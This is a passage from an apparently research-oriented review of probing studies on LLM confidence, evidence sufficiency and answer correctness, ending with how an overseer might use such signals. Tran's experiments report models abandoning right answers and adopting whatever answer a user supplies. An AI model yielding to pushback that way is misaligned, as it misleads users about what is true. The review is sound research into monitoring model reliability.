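The order of the layers suggests that the line break collects information from the answer and the prompt's last token then retrieves it. There are other routes too, since blocking the last token's access to the line break had no effect in the longer prompt with ten labels, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between. Half the ratings changed when no later token could use the answer's final token, compared with 20% when the line break alone could use it.

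Steering the hidden state just before the answer, restoring it, or replacing it with an average did not change the model's stated confidence. The model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word at that position, so this result counts against the simplest first-order account, in which stated confidence depends on the hidden state that produced the answer. However, the answer was already fixed in the prompt, so the model could have reassessed at later tokens how well it fits the question, using the same knowledge that produced it.

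The prompt also opens by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave earlier. So the experiment shows that Gemma evaluates an answer before it is asked for a rating, but not that it evaluates every answer as it writes. Most of the results held for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, information about confidence built up over the written reasoning. Replacing the state at the line break with an average made no difference in that model, probably because the end of the reasoning contained the same information.

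### More than the probability of the answer

Kumaran and colleagues measured how much of the variation in stated confidence the answer's probability could explain. Six summaries of the token probabilities, including their average and their minimum, together explained 10%. Hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%. This favours a second-order account, although it compares six numbers with the hidden states' 5,376. The six summaries also cover only the words of the chosen answer, so they leave out how the model divided the remaining probability among other answers, which a first-order system could also use.

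Despite the additional information, stated confidence separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Stated confidence also varied with the prompt. When the model rated the same questions in two formats, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63.

### Errors the model flags and errors it can fix

If a model evaluates its answers separately from producing them, it should sometimes reject an answer it has just given. In the error-detection experiment, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and stated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer. Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its second answers were right 79.2% of the time.

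Kumaran and colleagues tested what predicts these outcomes among the wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs, with a range where their analyses gave different values. The second column covers only the 856 wrong answers that the model changed.

| Predictor | Which errors the model flagged | Which changed answers became right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence | 0.48–0.53 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70–0.74 | 0.52 |
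| Probe at the line break | 0.89–0.96 | 0.61 |

Stated confidence and the probe helped predict which errors Gemma would flag, but answer-confidence did not. This is good evidence against a first-order account based on answer-confidence. However, the probe mainly predicts the model's verdict. Across all questions, its score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model endorsed or rejected the answer, and at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Like stated confidence in the abstention experiments, the probe's score may reflect commitment to an answer more than the answer's accuracy.

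The second column bears on sufficiency, because a model that can fix its error without help already had what it needed to answer correctly. The probe's AUROC of 0.61 is better than chance but too low to be much use. It rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 when the researchers showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model. That test is easier because Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly itself, so the probe could succeed by detecting whether Gemma knew the subject.

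The researchers also trained a probe for P(IK), using 20 sampled answers to each question. The cosine between its direction and the verdict probe's was 0.007, and they conclude that error detection is independent of what the model knows. A cosine near zero is weak support for that conclusion. Stronger evidence comes from adding the verdict probe to a predictor of whether the second answer was right. The predictor already included P(IK), stated confidence, answer-confidence and the verdict itself, and the probe raised its AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934, a small gain in information.

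Patching showed that the line-break state can affect the verdict. The score d′ measures how well Gemma tells right answers from wrong ones, and it is 0 when Gemma endorses both equally often. Disrupting the answer's tokens cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line-break state raised it to 0.89. But replacing that state with an average in an otherwise normal run had almost no effect. The answer's last token seems to carry the same information, because disrupting both it and the line-break state did more damage in the middle layers than disrupting the token alone.

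The evaluation is only partly independent of the process that produces the answer. On one set of questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of plausible wrong answers from another model, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. The prompt attributed all of them to a "candidate", so bias toward its own answers cannot explain the difference. More likely, the false belief that led to an error also leads the model to judge that error correct.

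### Separate directions for success and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miranda Muqing Miao and Lyle Ungar, compares stated confidence with accuracy inside models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. In another, they asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to solve the problem, without solving it. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers among 50 sampled for each question. They used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so their accuracy probe estimates model-relative sufficiency and cannot show whether a particular answer is right.

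In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the stated-confidence probe explained 85%. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, but this alone is weak evidence that the properties are separate. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each property and tried to predict each property from the other's directions, which explained at most 5.6% of the variation. When they removed the ten accuracy directions, the stated-confidence probe kept at least 96% of its original fit, and when they removed the ten confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. The hidden states contained information that helped predict whether the model would succeed, but stated confidence had little connection with it.

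A third prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. The researchers compared two difference-of-means vectors, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the vectors rose to 0.26 at layer 21. With the third prompt, it fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15. The researchers call this the *reasoning contamination effect*. They suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of confidence, which would inflate its ratings on the hardest problems.

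The evidence does not fully support the name. In the joint prompt, the rating comes first, and the hidden states are from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. Being asked to do both tasks was enough to change the directions. The negative cosine also does not show that the model gave higher ratings to problems it was more likely to get wrong.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) also reports a result that counts against the proposed explanation. The longer an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reasoned, the lower its stated confidence, with a correlation of −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty. Cacioli considers this consistent with reasoning contamination, but if effort inflated confidence, longer reasoning should have raised it. Cacioli also offers a simpler explanation, that harder questions take more words and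 receive lower confidence.

### Making the stated number match the forecast

Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. To build a steering direction, they first asked the model to rate its confidence under eleven different instructions, some to be cautious and others to trust its own reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state behind low ratings from the average behind high ones. Adding the resulting direction changed stated confidence smoothly. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward steering and 86% with the strongest upward steering.

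The high and low ratings being compared come from the same question under different prompt framings. The comparison therefore controls for the question but not for the framing, contrary to what the researchers say. As a result, the direction may reflect how cautiously the model has been told to speak. It can still be useful for changing the rating, but it does little to explain why a model is normally more confident about one question than another.

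The correction has three steps:

1. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem.
2. A curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that produces that confidence on average.
3. The model rates itself 50 times with this steering, and the average becomes its stated confidence.

The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the correction cannot affect its answer. On mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6:

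| Model | Calibration error before, in points | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

This is a large improvement in what a user would be told. But the steered model mostly repeats the probe's estimate. Anyone able to steer the model could report that estimate directly, without 50 extra replies, and the comparison did not include this option. The correction also does not show that the model can learn to use its own forecast, because the probe has to supply a new target for every question.

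### Why the two accounts can both be right

Stated confidence reflects a sophisticated evaluation of the answer in one line of work, but is almost unrelated to the model's chance of success in the other. These results conflict less than they seem to because the experiments measured different things.

| | Kumaran and colleagues on stated confidence | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B, trained to follow instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, base version |
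| What the model rates | An answer it has already given | Its ability to solve a problem |
| Position of the hidden states | Just after the answer | End of the prompt, before any answer |
| Comparison | Probability of the answer's words | Share of 50 answers that are right |

An evaluation can be separate from the answer's probability and still be inaccurate. Gemma's stated confidence contained information that the token probabilities lacked, but it was slightly worse than they were at identifying right answers. Some of that information may concern commitment, familiarity or the model's habits in using the confidence labels.

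Stated confidence also depends on model size and prompt format. Cacioli asked seven instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to answer 524 trivia questions and give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, right or wrong. Two of the models never went below 50%. Rescaling can't recover differences between questions when nearly all the ratings are the same. The larger Gemma 3 27B, however, used both ends of its scale.

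Small models don't always give such uniform ratings. Each of Cacioli's seven models, including Qwen2.5 7B, gave ratings of 95% or more at least 72% of the time. But in the experiments on the line break, Qwen2.5 7B rated its finished answer by choosing among ten labels, and it often picked moderate ones. Those ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65. Cacioli also tried ten labels, but told the models to judge "the answer above" before they had given one. Five of the seven then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, so a badly placed request for confidence can disrupt the answer.

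### Confidence before and after solving

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of timing by asking models for their confidence before and after they answered questions on facts, logic and mathematics. The models included the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The later rating was better calibrated and better at identifying right answers in nearly all settings. The improvement was largest for mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal how hard it is.

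In the open models, Kale also trained probes on hidden states at the two points where the model was about to state its confidence. The probes' AUROCs were higher than those of stated confidence by 0.05 to 0.11 before the answer and by 0.07 to 0.15 after it. The comparison is uneven because only the probes were trained on graded answers, but it does show that the gap between what hidden states contain and what the model states remains after the model answers.

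Measuring confidence after the answer takes more than twice as much computation as measuring it before, because the model has to write the answer first. Kale's *future confidence distillation* tries to predict the later confidence before the model answers. A probe trained on hidden states after the answer estimates the probability t that the model's answer to each training question is right. A second predictor estimates t from only the hidden state before the answer, and is trained to minimise the sum of (ĉ − t)², where ĉ is its estimate. The table gives average AUROCs for the five open models.

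| Questions | Ordinary probe, before the answer | Distilled predictor, before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The distilled predictor has the same input as the ordinary probe, so its advantage must come from better training targets. A probability such as 0.6 is more informative than a label of "right" or "wrong". The predictor also worked on new datasets of the same kind as its training data, but did much worse on other kinds, for example when it was trained on facts and tested on mathematics.

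Probes gained only 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC once there was a particular answer to assess (the difference between the first and last columns). On these questions, then, most of what they could detect about correctness was already available before there was an answer.

### When a user pushes back

If the different measures of confidence all reflected one belief, they should move together when that belief changes. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this by replying to a model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 59.5% right. The user then asked again, agreed, said the answer was wrong and suggested a different incorrect answer, or said it was wrong and gave the correct one. Tran recorded stated confidence, answer-confidence, P(True) and the output of a correctness probe trained on the first answers and not retrained.

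| Follow-up | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Answer-confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Gives the correct answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell in every case, even when the user agreed or when accuracy rose by 25 points. Answer-confidence rose when the user asked again, perhaps because repeating an answer is easy. P(True) hardly changed on average except under persuasion. It fell by 0.85 on questions where the user persuaded the model to abandon a right answer, so it often indicated that the new answer was doubtful even though the model had adopted it.

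Persuasion also changed which measure best predicted correctness. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63 for answer-confidence and from 0.85 to 0.65 for the probe, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86. Stated confidence improved from 0.56 to 0.73, although the confidence levels themselves remained far below actual accuracy. A ranking of confidence measures from single questions may therefore not hold in a conversation.

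The probe's score rose even on wrong answers that the model kept after the user asked again. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true. In Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, in Llama-3-8B, the score also rose on questions the probe had not been trained on, but this did not happen reliably in four other models. The fall in stated confidence was specific to Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four replies. The measures disagreed in all the models. Tran did not use steering, so the experiment can't show whether one measure influences another.

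### Missing evidence or a doubtful answer

Even a perfectly calibrated rating does not show why confidence is low. In Li and colleagues' examples, a medical case with missing test results and a convoluted question supplied with all its documents had the same success rate of 0.2. Miao and Ungar's method steers stated confidence towards the success rate, so it would give both the same rating.

Like the abstention experiments, the trivia experiments did not vary the evidence, so they cannot show how stated confidence responds when evidence is missing. Tran did add evidence to questions that models had answered wrongly twice. A retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected 67 to 76% of these errors, while one without it corrected 2 to 12%. Asking again corrected at most 3%. This suggests the models lacked a fact and would not have found it by reconsidering. But they also tended to adopt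 whatever answer a user supplied, so they may have copied some of the corrected answers rather than used the evidence.

Letting models abstain did not reveal why they were in doubt. When Tran allowed Qwen2.5-7B to abstain, it declined 94% of the questions it had answered wrong twice, but also 62% of those it had answered right twice. The video models in the readiness experiments had a more specific option, "Not enough evidence yet", but rarely chose it.

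A few studies ask models questions that nearly separate the two reports. Wagner asked for P(IK) before the answer and P(True) after it, and on other questions asked whether the premise was false. P(IK) forecasts success, so it combines having the evidence with using it correctly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Confidence estimation for LLMs in multi-turn interactions*. According to Tran, they give models hints over several turns and compare stated confidence and P(True) with P(Sufficient), a new score that concerns the evidence.

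A model asked to rate both its evidence and its answer could base both ratings on the same general estimate of confidence. A stricter test would collect both ratings for all four combinations of sufficient or insufficient evidence and right or wrong answers. If the model has enough evidence but makes a calculation error, it should rate the evidence high and the answer low. If it answers correctly using a fact from its training that the supplied document lacks, it should rate the evidence low and the answer high.

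## One signal, two or many

Researchers have looked for sufficiency and correctness signals with different labels and at different points in a model's processing, so success in one experiment is often weak evidence about another. The table compares seven experiments.

| Experiment | Label | Where the signal is | Right and wrong answers kept apart? | Main controls | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
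| Slobodkin and colleagues | Passage contains the answer or not | First token of the reply | No | Prompts with and without a hint | Erasing the signal reduced refusals |
| Lavi and colleagues | Passage contains the answer or not | Formatting tokens after the prompt | No | Tests on other datasets | Adding the direction increased refusals |
| Wagner | Question has an answer or not | Last token of the prompt | Yes | Training without wrong answers; a classifier given only the words | None |
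| Ben-Ami and colleagues | Evidence on screen or not | Last token of the prompt | Yes | Same frames with another question; elapsed time; human judges | Adding evidence-related directions made models answer |
| Li and colleagues | Share of ten sampled answers that are right | Probabilities of two possible replies | No, the label averages them | Same problem with more or less evidence | None, but training changed the model |
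| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Answer right or wrong | End of the question | Yes, but every question had an answer | A text classifier; tests on other datasets | None |
| Kumaran and colleagues | The model's stated confidence | Line break after the answer | Only to check accuracy | Probabilities of the answer's words | Steering and swapping states changed the rating |

Only Wagner and Ben-Ami and colleagues varied both whether the model had enough to answer and whether its answer was right, and distinguished between the two. The experiments on reading tasks put right and wrong answers in one class, and those on correctness and stated confidence used only questions that had answers.

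The two best designs still have gaps. Wagner did not intervene on the hidden states. Ben-Ami and colleagues did, but along directions other than their probe's, and they did not measure how the edit affected a correctness signal. Both experiments also used hidden states from before the answer, when a correctness signal could only predict whether the answer would be correct. Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation of the finished answer, but they used trivia questions without accompanying evidence, so they could not vary the evidence. None of the seven experiments compares that later evaluation with a sufficiency signal on the same questions.

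### Reading the question or reading the model

A probe that predicts a model's errors may rely on features that make a question hard for any model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer correctly. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's errors as well as Qwen's own do, then a probe's success on Qwen is no evidence that Qwen has special information about itself. The researchers call the difference the *premium gap*:

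premium gap = AUROC of a probe on the model's own states − AUROC of the best probe on another model's states.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but does not answer questions. The researchers later added Qwen3 32B. They used mathematics problems and factual questions asked without documents. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question.

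On the full test sets, a model's own states had little or no advantage, possibly because models tend to succeed on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on Llama's states can predict Qwen's success fairly well by predicting Llama's. To remove this shortcut, the researchers tested the same trained probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the range of premium gaps across the four models, using the best layer for each.

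| Dataset | Subject | All questions | Questions where models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | Facts | −0.011 to 0.011 | 0.005 to 0.065 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | −0.007 to 0.031 | 0.012 to 0.081 |
| HotpotQA | Facts | −0.012 to 0.024 | 0.031 to 0.045 |
| MATH | Mathematics | −0.016 to 0.004 | −0.007 to 0.011 |
| GSM1K | Mathematics | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to 0.015 |

On the disputed factual questions, every model's own states predicted better than another model's states, though the advantage was not statistically clear in every case. On MATH there was no real difference. On GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 school word problems, another model's states were usually better, but each pair of the three original models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

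The factual advantage is small. The published percentages imply that the models' own probes had an AUROC of about 0.53 to 0.61 on the disputed factual questions, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.8 on all factual questions. Most of what a probe can predict about a model's factual errors can therefore also be predicted from another model. Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 comparison of two models' P(IK) suggested the same.

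The test on disputed questions also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose a probe on Llama's states has learned to predict Qwen's success partly from signs that Llama will succeed. On the disputed questions, Llama succeeds exactly when Qwen fails, so those signs make the probe's predictions worse. A premium gap still implies that hidden states contain some information specific to one model, but its size does not measure how much a model's own states add to what can be detected from other models' states.

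The factual gap was near zero in early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the models. Ashuach and colleagues think the gap appears when each model retrieves facts from its own memory. Much of the rest of the signal seems to be familiarity with the question's subject. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75% of their advantage over guessing.

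The lack of a gap in mathematics applies only to the moment before the model starts working. Information specific to one attempt can appear later. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe often distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same puzzle, which it could not have done from the puzzle alone.

This explanation casts the most doubt on correctness signals measured before an answer, including Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction and Wagner's correctness probes. Neither experiment compared probes on different models' states. The same doubt applies to SuffiCE, Li and colleagues' method for predicting success rates, because the largest Qwen model predicted Kimi's success about as well as Kimi did.

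Answerability and evidence readiness are less vulnerable because their labels are the same for every model, so the signal is no less real if another model's states also contain the information. The risk is that a probe's score doesn't depend on whether the evidence fits the question. Word choice could explain much of Wagner's result on SelfAware, but the crossed video design rules out scores based on the question or the frames alone. On another dataset, Ben-Ami and colleagues kept the frames but substituted a different question, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.832 to 0.546. Their probe therefore depends on the match between question and evidence. It may still measure only what any competent viewer would need to answer, and nothing specific to this model.

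### Features for uncertainty, error or both

A correctness probe may also combine several signals. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to try to separate two of them in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the four options. They called the quarter of questions with the least even spread "confident" and the quarter with the most even spread "uncertain", and left out the rest.

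They then made two comparisons for each feature. To find uncertainty features, they compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers. To find incorrectness features, they compared confident wrong answers with confident right answers. A feature that was more active in only one comparison counted as "pure", and one that was more active in both counted as "mixed". To test what the features do, they set them to zero while the model answered.

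| Feature type | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppression on Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 | One feature alone lowered it by 10.2 points |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 | Single features lowered it by 0.03 points on average |
| Mixed | 102 | 934 | 55 selected features together raised it by 1.1 points |

Suppressing the 55 mixed features also made Llama much more decisive, cutting its measure of spread from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing a similarly selected set of random features had almost no effect. In Gemma, suppressing the selected mixed features raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the models.

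The three effects are less comparable than they look, because the researchers chose the 55 mixed features whose suppression reduced spread without lowering accuracy. When they required only a reduction in spread, 86 features passed, and suppressing these lowered accuracy by 10.8 points. When they kept only the pure uncertainty features that could each be suppressed without lowering accuracy, suppressing them together did little harm. The contrast between essential uncertainty features and harmful mixed ones therefore comes partly from how the researchers selected the features.

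The "pure incorrectness" category is especially fragile. When the researchers divided all the questions at the median spread, instead of using the two extremes, only 7.5% of these features in Llama and 16.4% in Gemma kept their label. Most of the others became mixed. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. At their significance level, roughly 250 out of 10,000 features unrelated to error would look more active on wrong answers by chance, about as many as the 255 they found in Llama. Some of the incorrectness features may therefore be flukes, which would also explain why suppressing them did nothing.

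In Llama, the pure incorrectness features were near chance at predicting whether an answer was right. Just three mixed features from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for the spread of the output probabilities. In this experiment, the useful information about correctness came from features that also track uncertainty. This is evidence against a strong correctness signal separate from confidence, at least in single features of these two models.

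Every MMLU question has an answer among its options and comes with no evidence that could be incomplete, so the experiment does not separate sufficiency from correctness. It weakens the interpretation of correctness probes, including Wagner's, but does not affect that of the answerability probe. Tran found that a correctness probe's score can rise on wrong answers a model keeps, which raises a related doubt. The signal researchers call correctness may combine uncertainty, familiarity and commitment, in proportions that depend on the training questions.

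### A different direction for each dataset

If the mixture varies between datasets, probes trained on different datasets should find different directions. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) trained a separate probe for each of 16 datasets, using models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The datasets covered facts, science, common sense, mathematics and programming. Although the title refers to uncertainty, the probes were trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

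Most probes predicted correctness better than chance on their own dataset, but many were close to chance on others. The cosines between the probes' directions were mostly near zero. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models have several distinct kinds of uncertainty. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, probes trained on any of three sets of mathematics problems worked on the other two, and probes transferred to some extent between sets of factual questions. Probes on models trained to follow instructions also transferred better than those on the base versions.

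The low cosines are weak evidence, since two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still give related scores. The poor transfer is stronger evidence, but it was measured by accuracy at a fixed threshold. In reading tasks and video, probes could rank new cases well even when their old thresholds misclassified many of them. Some of the 16 probes may have had the same problem.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, avoided this problem by using AUROC. They studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They gave the model right and wrong answers to each question and probed the hidden state at the last token. Since every question had both kinds of answer, a sufficiency signal that depends only on the question could not separate them. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97.

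To find how many dimensions are needed to capture the signal, the researchers reduced each hidden state to the few directions most closely related to correctness and trained probes on 1 to 32 of these directions. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions in every model and then declined. In GPT-2, for example, the AUROC fell from 0.758 with three dimensions to 0.621 with 32, because the extra dimensions mostly added noise.

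A single dimension came within 0.07 of the best AUROC in every model, and within 0.03 in the largest model. The number of useful dimensions also depends on how many labelled examples are available to estimate them. Finding two to eight useful dimensions therefore does not mean that a model has two to eight correctness signals. Cho and colleagues do not identify what the individual dimensions represent. Any rotation of the axes within the same small space would work equally well, so the first axis need not represent familiarity, nor the second uncertainty.

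They also tested whether the signal affects behaviour. Steering Qwen2 7B one way along the probe's direction raised its error rate on 617 new questions from 56% to 61%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 52%. Random directions had little effect. This is some evidence that a correctness direction can influence what a model answers, although the effect is modest and comes from questions designed to mislead. In another test, removing the direction reduced a probe to guessing. The researchers therefore call the direction necessary, but the test shows only that it is necessary for the probe's detection, not for the model to answer.

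Transfer was poor here too. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, mostly well below chance, which a bad threshold cannot explain. Training on several datasets together raised the average on datasets left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models with at least a billion parameters, but it hardly helped the three GPT-2 models.

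A model can therefore have a shared correctness signal even if separate probes find nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose every dataset contains the same moderately useful signal of correctness, plus a stronger one of its own, such as which topics the model finds easy. A probe trained on one dataset will rely mainly on that dataset's own signal and fail on the others. A probe trained on several datasets has to use the signal they share. The failures of single-dataset probes cast doubt on any claim to have found *the* correctness direction, including the trivia direction that failed on word problems, but they don't establish that there are 16 independent signals.

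The evidence for a shared signal is somewhat better for sufficiency. Wagner's probes trained on SelfAware detected CREPE's false premises with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70, close to the 0.69 to 0.73 for probes of the same kind trained on CREPE itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe also separated questions about invented countries from questions about real ones, with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. SelfAware's philosophical puzzles have little vocabulary in common with questions about invented countries, so the probes must be detecting more than shared wording.

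This sharing has limits, since SelfAware probes were near chance on mathematics problems with missing information in Kamiński and colleagues' tests. Ben-Ami and colleagues' readiness probes transferred well to unseen families of video, but they had been trained on several other families together, and such training also helped correctness probes. None of these researchers tested whether answerability in text and readiness in video share a direction in one model. Both "enough to answer" and "right" may therefore each refer to several internal signals.

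### A verdict that the answer misses

A signal can also be present inside a model and have no effect on its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied this by asking models whether a candidate conclusion follows from a set of premises, with only "YES" or "NO" allowed as a reply. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, although half were invalid. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

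When a model must choose between "YES" and "NO", its choice depends on one number, the margin

m = u·h,

where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the vectors the model uses to score the two words. If m is positive the model answers "YES", and if m is negative it answers "NO". Everything else in the hidden state is irrelevant to this choice.

A correct verdict can fail to affect the answer in two ways. The verdict may vary along a direction perpendicular to u, and so not change m. Or m may rank the cases correctly but have the same sign for all of them. For example, if m is 5 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, the model outputs "YES" for both. Distinguishing these failures requires comparing the probe with the margin, whose AUROC is near 0.5 in the first case and high in the second.

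| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a new threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the smallest model, the main problem was the threshold. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Resetting the threshold using logical structures other than the one under test raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because it moved the average margin close to zero while largely preserving the order of the cases. The largest model did worse than the middle one because 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

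The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest, so in this task most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. Some of that knowledge wasn't about the logic. A probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises, because some invalid conclusions are implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusions used the same words in swapped roles, removing the premises cut the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model did compute something from the premises in those cases.

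A probe on hidden states cannot recover a judgement that the model has not made, as a second task shows. The model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. With four to six moves, the margin reached only 0.54 and the probe 0.58. With two or three moves, they reached 0.59 and 0.70.

The readout argument is compatible with a sufficiency signal, but it is a reason to doubt that a model which answers without enough evidence must be concealing the lack, or that only a probe could reveal it. Slobodkin and colleagues' results fit a threshold problem well, since a hint in the prompt was enough to make the models decline far more often.

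Answers to Wagner's direct question about false premises also show signs of a misplaced threshold. Qwen2.5 7B gave sound premises an average probability of 0.93 of being sound, and false premises 0.84. Both figures are far above one half, so a yes-or-no reply would usually be "yes" for either kind. The probabilities still ranked the questions with an AUROC of 0.64. The probe ranked them better, which a misplaced threshold cannot explain.

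The video models may likewise rarely choose "Not enough evidence yet" because of a threshold. The probability of that option might rise when evidence is missing without becoming the highest. But picking the best of several windows needs no threshold, and on ActivityNet-Captions, using the probe to pick worked far better than asking the model whether it had enough evidence. The model's reply to a direct question seems to leave out information that its hidden states contain, although the probe had the advantage of labelled examples.

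Misconceptions may produce the same kind of failure for correctness. In Cho and colleagues' tests of Qwen2 7B on three ordinary datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a score from the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, the hidden-state score still reached 0.93, but P(True) fell to 0.48, which changing a threshold could not fix. However, TruthfulQA probes transfer poorly, so the hidden-state score may partly reflect what distinguishes right from wrong answers in that dataset in particular.

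Li and colleagues' SuffiCE is harder to interpret. Training improved the ranking of the model's replies as well as their calibration, so it did more than move a threshold. But because training changed the model's weights, the improvement could come from better access to an existing signal or from a new signal.

The visible form of an answer could also explain the success of probes that use hidden states after the answer. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on new material, while the hidden-state probes had 0.82 to 0.84. The models often failed visibly, by writing fragments. Short trivia answers offer fewer such clues. Kumaran and colleagues' steering shows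 that the state after an answer affects the model's rating, but not that the state contains more information about the answer's correctness than a reader could get from the question and answer.

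## What an overseer could do with these signals

An overseer, whether a person or a program, could use a sufficiency signal and a correctness signal together to decide what to do with an answer. The four cases from the question about Ali's country call for different responses.

| Case | Response |
|---|---|
| Enough and right | Accept the answer |
| Enough and wrong | Check the answer, for example by redoing the reasoning or giving the same evidence to a stronger model |
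| Not enough and right | Fetch evidence, so that a reader can confirm the answer |
| Not enough and wrong | Fetch evidence, and stop without answering if none turns up |

The overseer sees only two imperfect scores, so it can't be certain which case applies. A low sufficiency score is a reason to search, whatever the correctness score, although an answer that is probably right from memory may be good enough for a casual question. The systems described earlier cover parts of this scheme, but none chooses among all four responses. Wagner's two thresholds withhold answers, Wagner's premise gate chooses a prompt, and the video gate waits for more frames.

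### When one confidence score picks the wrong remedy

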